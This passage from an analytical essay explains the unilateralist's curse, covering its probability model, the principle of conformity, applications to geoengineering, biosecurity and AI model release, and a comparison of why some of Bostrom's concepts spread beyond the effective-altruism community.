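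The clearest historical example in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one to do so, whatever the others chose. The country had virtually no wild rabbits until 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

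### The model

In the model, N agents each consider an act that any of them could carry out alone. The act has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would benefit people overall and negative if it would harm them. Nobody knows V*, so each agent estimates it. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its random error doesn't depend on anyone else's. An agent acts if her estimate is above zero.

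If the act is harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, all N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If five agents can act, all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the harmful act happens 58 per cent of the time. If the five follow a majority vote instead, at least three of them have to make the same mistake, and that happens only 3 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic covers other arrangements, and an act that is as good as this one is bad:

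| Who can bring the act about | Chance it happens if V* = −1 | Chance it happens if V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | under 0.1% | 42% |
| Any one of five, if each waits for an estimate above 1.1 | 9% | 95% |

When five agents are each free to act alone, a good act almost always happens, but only 3 percentage points more often than under a majority vote, while a harmful act happens 55 points more often. If every possible act had a value of either +1 or −1, letting the five act freely would be better than voting only if about 95 per cent of the acts were good.

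The group in the model leans towards action because the most optimistic estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. This happens even though no member is selfish or individually biased towards action. Bostrom and Douglas describe it as the obverse of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed that a large group of independent and fairly reliable judges will nearly always be right if the majority decides.

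The curse also works in reverse. When all five agents must agree, any one of them can block a good act by mistake, so the act goes ahead only 42 per cent of the time. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has such a veto. Many vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but some may reflect a different estimate of the common good. The United States, for instance, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

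### The winner's curse

The model has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose five oil companies bid for a field worth £100 million to any of them, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of £10 million. The average estimate will be about right, but the highest will typically be around £112 million. If each company bids its estimate, the winner will usually pay too much. A careful bidder works out what the field would be worth if her estimate were the highest, and bids less than her estimate.

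The two curses differ in whom the mistake harms. The oil company wants the field for itself and loses its own money, so a firm that keeps overbidding either learns or goes bankrupt. A unilateralist is trying to benefit everyone, and everyone is harmed if she is wrong, so she may never suffer enough from her mistake to become more careful.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where several people are acting for the common good and any one of them could do or block something alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the expected effect of the curse. The paper describes three ways to do this.

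One remedy is deliberation, in which the agents share their evidence and reasoning. In the model, if the five agents average their estimates and act on the result, the harmful act happens only about 1 per cent of the time. In practice, people may not know who else could act, and well-informed people often still disagree. When the question is whether to reveal a dangerous discovery, telling the others may itself be the act in dispute.

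An agent can also adjust her own threshold without talking to anybody. Her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, since otherwise the act will happen anyway. She should therefore ask how good the act is likely to be, given that hers is the most favourable estimate in the group. If true values are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when two people can act, and above 1 when four can. With five, the best threshold is about 1.1. If all five use it, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58 to 9 per cent, and the good act still happens 95 per cent of the time. But choosing the threshold requires knowing roughly how many people could act and how unreliable their estimates are, and Bostrom and Douglas doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

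The remaining method is deference, where people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person could decide, the harmful act would happen 16 per cent of the time, the same as with a single agent, though nobody would accept such a rule. More realistically, people could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. National laws help less with a global problem, because the act will go ahead in whichever country most favours it.

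Someone must also decide who should take part in a vote. The simplest rule is to include everyone who could carry out the act, but this favours enthusiasts, because people who thought a technology dangerous may have chosen not to develop it. It also excludes the millions of others whom the act might affect. Bostrom and Douglas leave the question open. This is a serious gap when the vote is imaginary, because someone keen to act can imagine an electorate that agrees with her.

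### Rebels who were right

Some members of the community object that lone action has mostly done good. Their examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack.

Bostrom and Douglas concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history go better. Their own hard case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. In their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) had also granted that the principle might have required Galileo to give in to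 the Church.

The model allows a more precise test of the objection. The chance that exactly one of the five agents favours an act is about 150 times as high when the act's value is −1 as when it is +1. So if the model described the situations of people like Ellsberg, lone rebels would very rarely be right. Successful rebels are more memorable than failed ones, which partly explains why lone rebels seem to have been right so often. But it is more likely that many of these situations don't fit the model.

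The slaveholders who opposed Tubman weren't making honest estimates of the common good. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had worked on the policy that the documents discredited, and anyone who leaked them risked prison. Doctors who rejected Semmelweis's advice had learned the same mistaken theories of disease, so their errors weren't independent. Voting doesn't help when agents share an error. Five agents who all make the same error amount to one agent, and the harmful act happens 16 per cent of the time with or without a vote. Petrov had only minutes to decide and no group of equals to consult.

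Forces such as loyalty, fear of punishment and fear of looking foolish also hold people back. In the model, they would act like a higher threshold. If fear already makes each of the five agents wait for an estimate above 1.1, the curse is largely gone. If each then raises that threshold by another 1.1 out of respect for the principle of conformity, the good act happens only 46 per cent of the time. Bostrom and Douglas accept that conformity does harm where people are already too timid. They suspect that scientists are no longer timid enough for this to matter, because the profession honours originality and being first.

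The objection therefore works against a general habit of deferring to the majority. It is much weaker in a case like releasing a new engineered organism that spreads horizontally, where the people who could release it might all mean well, face little deterrent, and be unable to undo the result.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short reply in the same journal's online forum, set similar limits on the argument. He accepted it but asked where it mattered in practice. A researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even if her estimate is too hopeful, because later trials are there to catch such mistakes. Entrepreneurs are usually too optimistic about their own projects, but society benefits from their trying. Countries negotiating a treaty have to compare their estimates whether or not they have heard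 of the curse.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society hasn't built such checks, and he names rare but extreme disasters, badly regulated areas, and new technologies. The scientists who made flu viruses more transmissible, for instance, relied on reviewers with similar priorities and on procedures designed for ordinary laboratory risks. His example of poor regulation, leaded petrol in the 1920s, is less convincing as a case of the curse because its sellers had a financial reason to think well of it.

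### The free driver

Solar geoengineering is a standard example of the curse. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to block a little sunlight and cool the Earth. Bostrom and Douglas imagine twenty countries that could each do this. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

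Economists call a similar problem a free-driver externality. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts it with the free-rider problem, in which every country hopes others will make expensive cuts to carbon emissions and the world does too little. Cooling the planet with particles might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, so a single country could do it alone, and the world might get too much cooling. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the "dominant free driver" because its preference decides the outcome for all the others.

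Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling. Without an agreement, the last country cools the planet by 1.5°C. Weitzman suggests weighting each degree of excess cooling three times as heavily as each missing degree. On that measure, the five countries' total loss is 14.4 units, compared with 2.7 if nobody acts. The loss is smallest, at 2.5, with 0.2°C of cooling.

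Weitzman's solution is a voting rule whose threshold matches those weights. An increase in cooling needs three-quarters of the votes, and a decrease needs only one-quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.2°C, which is enough to pass. Only three would vote to go on to 0.4°C, so the cooling would stop at 0.2°C, the best level. Weitzman proved that the rule works in general under his assumptions. He called those assumptions heroic and naive because countries rarely accept binding votes.

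The free driver correctly judges that acting serves its own interests, perhaps because it has a hot climate and failing harvests. In the curse, the countries share a goal, and the one that acts has misjudged how to achieve it. Exchanging all their evidence would therefore mostly remove the curse, but it wouldn't stop the free driver. The curse also harms the country that acts, whereas the free driver gets its preferred climate at the others' expense. A real dispute over geoengineering would probably involve both problems, and more research could settle only the part that comes from error.

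Weitzman circulated his paper on the free driver in 2012, the same year Armstrong wrote a technical report on the curse. Neither idea seems to be borrowed from the other. The free driver has since become part of the economics of geoengineering. Later work citing Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* includes a 2023 article on geoengineering and carbon taxes by Daron Acemoglu and Will Rafey in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

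Both ideas require that many countries could act alone, which is now in doubt. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examined what it would take to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. According to the Salata Institute's *New paper* (2025), it concluded that only the United States and China could do this at scale over other countries' objections. In the model, reducing the number of possible actors from twenty to two lowers the chance of a harmful act from 97 to 29 per cent. Even a powerful country would hesitate if the cooling disrupted a rival's rainfall and risked a war. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment*, a guide for general readers, also stresses the constraints on powerful countries. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, a *Futures* paper from within the community, judges the danger of unilateral deployment overstated.

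Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, disagree. They think many states, and even some private groups, could afford to inject the particles. The disagreement may be partly about scale, since a small, short-lived programme needs far fewer aircraft than a steady 1°C of cooling. But none of these writers needs the curse to make the point, because the fear that one country might act alone is easy to understand without a model of random errors.

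### Uptake in biology

The best evidence that the curse has spread beyond the community comes from biosecurity. In January 2018, a journal published a paper on how to synthesise horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In *Horsepox synthesis*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the curse. He imagined a hundred scientists, one of whom pursues research that should be left alone. In the model, if each scientist has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent.

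This argument does use the concept for readers outside the community, but its writer, Gregory Lewis, was at Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Later that year, Lewis and colleagues, including Sandberg, published a paper on information hazards in a mainstream risk journal. It mentioned horsepox and pointed out that people without bad intentions can produce dangerous information, but it neither named the curse nor cited the 2016 paper. If Sandberg didn't use his own concept there, it isn't surprising that biomedical papers that name it are hard to find.

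The problem itself comes up often. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, worry about preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They cite an analysis in which 68 per cent of preprint servers did some screening before posting. If one server rejects a risky paper, its author can therefore try a less careful one, so the least cautious server determines whether the paper is posted. This is the structure of the curse, but Smith and Sandbrink discuss the risk in terms of information hazards and research that others could misuse.

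Gene drives are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so they can spread through a wild population and across borders. Bostrom and Douglas used them as an example of the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Specialists had similar concerns. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* argues that although New Zealand would benefit from a gene drive against its rats, releasing one without permission from every other country where the species lives would be highly irresponsible. *Global Governing Bodies*, which discusses drives against disease-carrying mosquitoes, calls for broad consensus among the countries affected.

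The model would have been useful here, because it shows a drawback of requiring everybody's permission. If twenty countries each have a veto, and each has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a gene drive that would do good, the chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses is 97 per cent. Universal consent therefore replaces the risk that one country wrongly goes ahead with the risk that one country wrongly blocks the rest. A high but not unanimous threshold, like Weitzman's three-quarters, would avoid the worst of both.

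### Uptake in AI and law

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the company hadn't known whether other laboratories would soon publish similar systems. The report recommends that laboratories communicate more, since the effect of one publication decision often depends on the others. This is close to the deliberation version of conformity, but the report presents it as a practical lesson from GPT-2. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya (2019) looked to other fields for ways to handle risky research, and proposed regular workshops and new institutions to support careful release.

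*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models one laboratory deciding whether to publish a model that both attackers and defenders could use. An attacker who can't get that model may find a substitute through theft, a leak, or a competitor's release. Each route has its own rate of success, and the rates add. If three routes each succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year, the attacker has a 45 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, against 18 per cent for one route alone. As in the unilateralist's curse, one success is enough, but the laboratory has to take the other routes as given, whereas the curse involves well-meaning people who could agree to hold back.

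*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also models a single decision-maker, a laboratory choosing whether to give defenders a new model before everyone else. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, early access for defenders was the best choice in 95 per cent of simulated cases. The curse does not apply here because the simulations model a defender against an adversary, not a group of honest agents.

Two papers on competition between AI developers come closer to the concept. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the 2016 article among its references. It examines a race in which developers hurry because they fear losing, which could be disastrous even if everyone judged the dangers correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the name in an argument about the curse's "flipside", in which one state learns how to control AI systems, shares the method,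 and other states adopt it. Half of this follows from the model, since one actor is enough to carry out a good act. The model gives no reason to expect others to copy that actor, so the other half needs separate support.

Searching legal journals for the first half of Bostrom's phrase produces many results but hardly any evidence of uptake, because legal writers use "unilateralism" in its ordinary sense. English speakers have used the word since at least 1926, at first for disarming without waiting for other countries to do the same, and since the 1960s for almost any action that a state takes alone. *Unfriendly Unilateralism* (Hakimi, 2014) is about states that punish lawbreaking countries outside any international process, and *Toxic Unilateralism* (Bohnert, 2025) is about the European Union's trade measures. Neither subject requires a group of agents with a shared goal, or any error of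 judgement. A state can act unilaterally when no other state could have done the same, and it can do so for purely selfish reasons.

No known statute, treaty or official guideline refers to the curse, and most of the precautions that would reduce it predate the concept. The Asilomar guidelines, for example, are four decades older than the 2016 paper. Outside the community, the concept has appeared only in a few citations and an occasional argument, and the claim that it spread rests largely on the spread of the problem it describes.

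Inside the community, the concept has become something like a rule of conduct. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* advises members of a group to deliberate before acting, set up a procedure for group decisions, or adopt a norm of deferring to one another. Members also cite the curse to talk each other out of risky projects. The model suits this setting best, since people who join a movement to do good are more likely than most to share a goal. But they also read the same books and forums, so their errors are less independent than the model assumes, and the judgment of a majority may be little better than that of one member.

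## What explains which concepts spread

Of the six concepts, the information hazard clearly spread, the unilateralist's curse is a doubtful case, and the other four mostly stayed in the community where they began. Any explanation of why some concepts spread has to account for all six.

### How ideas cross between fields

The best-known theory of why people adopt new things comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962. Much of his evidence concerned farming, including a study in which Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid seed corn. All but two had adopted it between 1928 and 1941, usually after trying it on part of their land for a few years. Rogers proposed that people adopt something sooner if it improves on what they already use (relative advantage), suits their values and needs (compatibility), is easy to understand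 (low complexity), can be tried on a small scale (trialability) and has results that other people can see (observability).

Maxipok does badly on several of Rogers's attributes. An official already has cost-benefit analysis, she can't try maxipok on part of her budget, and nobody can see a catastrophe it prevented. A journal, by contrast, can try restricting access to the data behind one hazardous paper. Rogers's attributes are difficult to use as an explanation because researchers usually ask about them after people have adopted something, when those people have every reason to call it an improvement.

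Ideas also differ from seed corn in that people change them as they adopt them. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied this at a zoology museum in Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors, hired field hands and university administrators had other reasons for taking part. They didn't need to agree on why a specimen mattered, because Grinnell gave his collectors precise instructions for gathering and describing it. Star and Griesemer coined "boundary object" for something that several groups share and each uses in its own way, but that keeps a common identity. California's bird and mammal species were boundary objects, and so was the state's terrain.

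Biosecurity researchers and AI researchers both quote Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, but biosecurity researchers apply it to dangerous methods and AI researchers apply it to leaked personal data. The term resembles a boundary object in this respect. However, the collectors and zoologists Star studied were building one collection together, whereas these two groups mostly work apart, so the shared term can hide the difference between them. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that people who borrowed her concept had concentrated on its flexibility and neglected the working arrangements around the object and the movement back and forth between loose and strict uses.

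The historian Ilana Löwy went further in defending loose concepts in a 1992 article on immunology. According to *Constructing childhood depression*, a study of experts in child psychiatry, she showed that imprecise concepts can help different scientific cultures produce new knowledge and form alliances, and that they needn't become more precise over time. Immunology's idea of the "self", which the body's defences distinguish from what is foreign, is a good example. Pradeu (2019) writes in *Immunology and individuality* that "self" and "nonself" came from philosophy and have been central to immunology since the 1940s, so a philosophical origin doesn't keep a term out of the sciences. But a loose term doesn't guarantee understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*, scientists' different uses of "self" reflect a field split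 into communities that barely talk to one another.

Strunz (2011), in *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?*, treats vagueness as a trade-off between precision and breadth. His example is resilience, for which one survey found ten categories of meaning. Some economists defined the resilience of farmland in south-east Australia as the distance between the groundwater and the level at which salt becomes a problem. That distance can be measured with a borehole, but the definition is useless for studying a city's flood risk. A broader definition would cover both cases but be harder to test. Strunz thinks researchers should choose between precision and breadth depending on the task, and he warns that a vague, pleasant-sounding word easily becomes a buzzword. Shell, for instance, advertised its extraction of oil from Canadian tar sands as "sustainable".

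Humanities scholars have been more interested in how a concept's meaning changes as it spreads. According to *traveling concepts*, a page from Zurich University of the Arts, the philosopher Isabelle Stengers proposed "nomadic concepts" in 1987, and the Dutch literary theorist Mieke Bal later took up the idea in *Travelling Concepts in the Humanities* (2002). Bal relies on close readings. For example, she follows "focalisation" from the study of whose eyes we see a story through to the analysis of paintings. Close reading is a good way to find out what happened to a concept that spread, but it can't explain why others didn't.

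### Sixty thousand new terms

In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) used software to pick out coherent phrases from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in Web of Science, a database covering every field of scholarship. They kept the 56,540 phrases that first appeared in 1993 or later, such as "proteomics" and "water footprint", and followed them until 2016. For each year, they used a phrase's circumstances to predict how many articles would contain it the next year.

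The percentages here are for a rise of one standard deviation, a fairly large but ordinary difference between terms. The best predictor was consistency, meaning that authors used a term alongside the same other terms year after year. A rise in consistency went with 53 per cent more articles. A rise in how firmly a term belonged to an established research topic went with 25 per cent more, and closer links to prominent ideas with 15 per cent more. Terms whose authors all collaborated with one another did worse, by 15 per cent per standard deviation. The prominence of the authors made only about a 5 per cent difference. These effects grew as terms got older.

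The last two results suggest that famous authors and a devoted following are not enough for a concept to spread. Bostrom's concepts have had both. The collaboration result also fits their history, since people who already worked together did much of the writing about them.

The result about consistency needs more caution, because popularity may cause consistency as well as result from it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. In 1999 it appeared alongside seven other concepts. By 2016 it appeared in 907 articles a year, alongside 19,935 other concepts, and its consistency score had risen from 0.51 to 0.98. A term that appears in hundreds of abstracts will tend to keep appearing with the same common concepts simply because there are so many abstracts. "Existential risk" is a partial counterexample, since it spread widely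 while writers used it very inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues also studied only academic journals, so their results don't cover laboratories' procedures or government rules.

Their figures are most useful as a baseline. After 14 years, the average new term was appearing in only about 9 to 12 articles a year across all of scholarship. New terms normally stay obscure, so the four concepts that spread little need less explaining than the one that spread.

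It has also become harder for concepts to spread. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, compared the abstracts that introduced new biomedical concepts with the abstracts that later used them, and measured how far each concept spread by how much the two differed in subject matter. Concepts introduced in 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less far than those introduced in 1980. The wording of the original papers explained a good part of this decline, because concepts introduced in common words spread further. Berkes and Gaetani suggest that plain language makes an idea easier for distant readers to understand but less precise for everyone. Authors who care most about recognition from their own colleagues will give up less precision. The same could be true of people who write mainly for LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where most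 readers already know the vocabulary.

### Six explanations and a scoring table

These theories and the history of the six concepts suggest six possible explanations, each of which amounts to a question about a concept:

1. Premises: how many disputed claims, especially moral ones, must a user accept?
2. Decision: does someone outside the community regularly face a choice that the concept would help with?
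3. Substitute: does the receiving field already have its own term for the job?
4. Name: could a stranger guess roughly what the term means without confusing it with something else?
5. Bridges: have people or journals with standing in another field introduced the concept there?
6. Reputation: does using the term seem to endorse the community's more controversial views?

In the table, 2 means that the answer favours spreading, 1 that it is mixed, and 0 that it is unfavourable.

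| Concept | Premises | Decision | Substitute | Name | Bridges | Reputation | Furthest uptake outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Little beyond citation |
| Astronomical waste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Used in argument, mainly by philosophers |
| Singleton | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Explained to general readers |
| Technological maturity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Used in argument, mainly about Bostrom's book |
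| Information hazard | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Written into a few procedures |
| Unilateralist's curse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cited, and used in an occasional argument |

Some of these scores are debatable. The unilateralist's curse gets 2 for premises because its main assumptions, that the agents share a goal and make independent mistakes, describe a situation rather than what is valuable. Someone who thinks those assumptions rarely hold would give it a lower score. "Astronomical waste" gets only 1 for its name because a stranger might think of space debris or an overspent budget. No concept gets 2 for reputation, because Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the source text for all six. Anyone scoring the concepts now already knows how they fared, which makes it easy to score the most widely spread one too generously.

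The information hazard scores 10 out of 12, the curse 7, and none of the others more than 4. That order is right at the top, but the totals mean little lower down. Technological maturity scores twice as much as astronomical waste, yet philosophers have argued about astronomical waste far more. Adding up the scores also treats the six explanations as equally important, and comparisons between particular concepts suggest that they aren't.

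### A concept needs someone to use it

The singleton is the clearest evidence that resting on few moral premises isn't enough for a concept to spread. A Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian could all use the definition without giving up any of their views. But nobody's ordinary work requires deciding whether the world is a singleton, whereas editors and laboratory managers do have to decide whether to publish a dangerous method.

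A concept can also spread despite contested premises if people need it for some task. In its standard form, cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar of benefit the same whether it goes to a millionaire or a pauper, which many philosophers reject. Regulators use it anyway because they need some way to compare a rule's costs with its benefits. Premises seem to matter less for whether a concept spreads than for which part of it does. "Existential risk" spread as a term for something very bad after most users had dropped the claim about humanity's lost potential. Maxipok couldn't spread that way because it consists entirely of the claim that avoiding existential catastrophe should come first.

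How far a concept spreads depends partly on whether a field already has a similar term. Some people in biology used "information hazard" alongside "dual-use research of concern" because it covered ideas and publicity as well as listed experiments, but official rules kept the older phrase. An existing term may therefore not stop people from discussing a new one, but it makes the new one unlikely to be written into law.

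A good name probably helps a word spread more than it helps the concept. The new terms in Cheng and colleagues' data include "CRISPR" and "fMRI", whose names mean nothing to outsiders, and both spread because researchers needed the techniques. A self-explanatory name attracts people who haven't read the definition. That helped "information hazard" spread, but it also led Chalkidis and Søgaard to use the term for misinformation, the opposite of what Bostrom meant.

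The effect of links between fields is harder to judge, because people tend to build them for concepts that already look useful. There is good general evidence that these links matter. In Cheng and colleagues' data, terms did considerably better when they appeared in interdisciplinary journals. Cheng and Weinberg (2025), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, found that biomedical researchers underuse new ideas from women, partly because female innovators have fewer connections than men. But the six concepts include something close to a controlled comparison. Sandberg helped write both the article on the unilateralist's curse and the paper that took information hazards into biosecurity. Both concepts therefore had the same link to that field, but he brought only information hazards into it.

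The comparison suggests that for a concept to spread, it must bear on a decision, and someone must be able to apply it with the powers she already has. A laboratory manager who worries about an information hazard can leave the method out of a paper. If she worries about the unilateralist's curse, she is supposed to consult rival laboratories or defer to a majority, but she may not be able to identify the people whose views count, and no one is responsible for organizing a vote.

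The unilateralist's curse is also newer than the information hazard, but its age doesn't fully explain its slow spread. Ten years after Bostrom's 2011 paper, researchers in both biosecurity and AI were already using the concept of an information hazard. The curse has now been in print for ten years and has not spread as far.

### Reputation and the dates

The community's unusual origins and later troubles may have limited the spread of its concepts by harming its reputation. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning large gifts to longtermist causes, and his fraud damaged the reputations of those around him, including Bostrom's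 institute.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, the critic who co-wrote the history of the field, was likely to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996. In it he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had spelled out a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. Bostrom released the email himself with an apology that called it disgusting, but some of his colleagues disapproved of the apology too. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and told him in August 2023 that it didn't consider him a racist. Oxford closed the institute the following April.

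These scandals cannot explain why the concepts did not spread, because outsiders were already ignoring them when FTX collapsed. By then maxipok and the singleton were 20 years old, astronomical waste was 19 and technological maturity was 9. Outsiders had ignored the concepts even in the community's best years. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence* after it came out in 2014. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and in 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Toby Ord to the General Assembly. This attention did not make "singleton" a term in international relations, although the bestselling *Superintelligence* discussed it. The concept of an information hazard, by contrast, reached RAND's procedure and *Science* in 2025, after all the scandals.

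Transhumanism is a better explanation because it was there from the beginning. It may well have put readers off the concept of technological maturity, which replaced "posthumanity" in Bostrom's scheme and which Cremer and Kemp object to partly because of its link to transhumanism. But transhumanism can't explain the whole pattern, since the concept of an information hazard came from the same author and circle and still spread.

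The institute's academic standing may have mattered more than its scandals. A study reported in Scientific American found that the spread of an idea depended on the prestige of the institution it came from. Oxford is as prestigious as any university, but an academic from another department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. Niel Bowerman, once its assistant director, said that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Its staff faced less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way. When they listed dangers to the institute in 2019, the risk that too much of their research would end up in private documents and have little wider effect got ten votes, and no danger got more than 15.

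This explains why outsiders came across fewer of the community's ideas than they might have, but not why they took up some and not others. Bostrom's paper on information hazards appeared in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, where biosecurity experts are unlikely to look.

The scandals could still slow uptake. To check, one could count the outsiders who cite each paper before and after 2022, allowing a year or two for articles already in preparation. The check would also need to include people who keep an idea but drop its name, because that is probably the easiest response to an embarrassing source.

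### A test case: differential technological development

An explanation based on six concepts should be tested on a seventh, differential technological development. Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced this strategy of delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. In biology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests while holding back the development of biological weapons. The order of arrival matters even if every technology arrives eventually. If a pathogen becomes easy to make in 2040, a vaccine platform ready in 2035 could save millions of people for whom one ready in 2045 would come too late.

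The concept does fairly well on the six questions. It has almost no moral premises, since nearly everyone would like the vaccine to come first, though users must believe that governments can influence the order in which technologies appear. It fits a decision that research funders make every year, and its name is long but understandable. However, economists already write about "directed technical change", the study of how prices and policy steer innovation. In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used it to argue that pollution taxes and temporary research subsidies could turn an economy towards clean technology. If fitting a decision matters most, the concept should have found outside users, but if substitutes limit a concept's spread, policymakers should be doing what it recommends under other names.

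The forecast about outside users was wrong for about 20 years, because the people who took up the concept were in the community or close to it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened it in 2012 into "differential intellectual progress", the idea that society's wisdom should grow faster than its technological power. Bostrom applied it to AI in *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that economic growth must eventually level off, so the order of discoveries matters more to the far future than their speed. Ord endorsed the idea in *The Precipice*.

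The first serious attempt to take the concept beyond its originating community came in 2022, when Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher who had co-written the article on preprints, published a proposal with Sandberg and others. They shortened the name to "differential technology development" and presented it as a principle of responsible innovation, an established topic in science policy. They started from clean energy, which policymakers already understood, and their version doesn't require anyone to care about the distant future. They distinguished three kinds of technology that funders could favour. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal plants. They recommended the principle to governments, philanthropists and companies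 deciding what research to support.

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", a programme for accelerating defensive technology. He wrote that the "d" could stand for "differential" as well as for defence, decentralisation and democracy. This brought a version of the idea to many technologists, but Buterin already had contact with the community, as Ough names him among the visitors to Bostrom's institute in the 2010s. No known statute uses either version of the phrase, although governments had been subsidising clean energy and vaccines for decades without it.

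The forecast about substitutes therefore held up better than the one about decisions. A concept seems to need a suitable decision, but somebody also has to describe it in terms that the people making the decision already use. Sandbrink and his colleagues did that for this idea, roughly as Lewis and his colleagues did for information hazards. The long delay also suggests that bridges matter more than they seemed to in the comparison between the curse and the information hazard. Bridges may not be able to spread a concept that nobody can use, but without one a usable concept may take decades to spread.

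### Six cases, mostly one author

This account is untested. With six explanations and six concepts, many different weightings of the explanations would fit the table equally well. Only one concept, the information hazard, has clearly succeeded, so every claim about what success requires depends on that case. If it succeeded because of something missing from the table, such as the sudden demand for rules about language models after 2020, the comparisons would be misleading.

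Because these concepts have one main author, his fame, style and transhumanism are constant across the comparison, which made it easy to compare reputation with the dates. For the same reason, the comparison can't show how much those things matter in general. A concept from an epidemiologist, or from a philosopher with no interest in the far future, might have fared differently in every respect.

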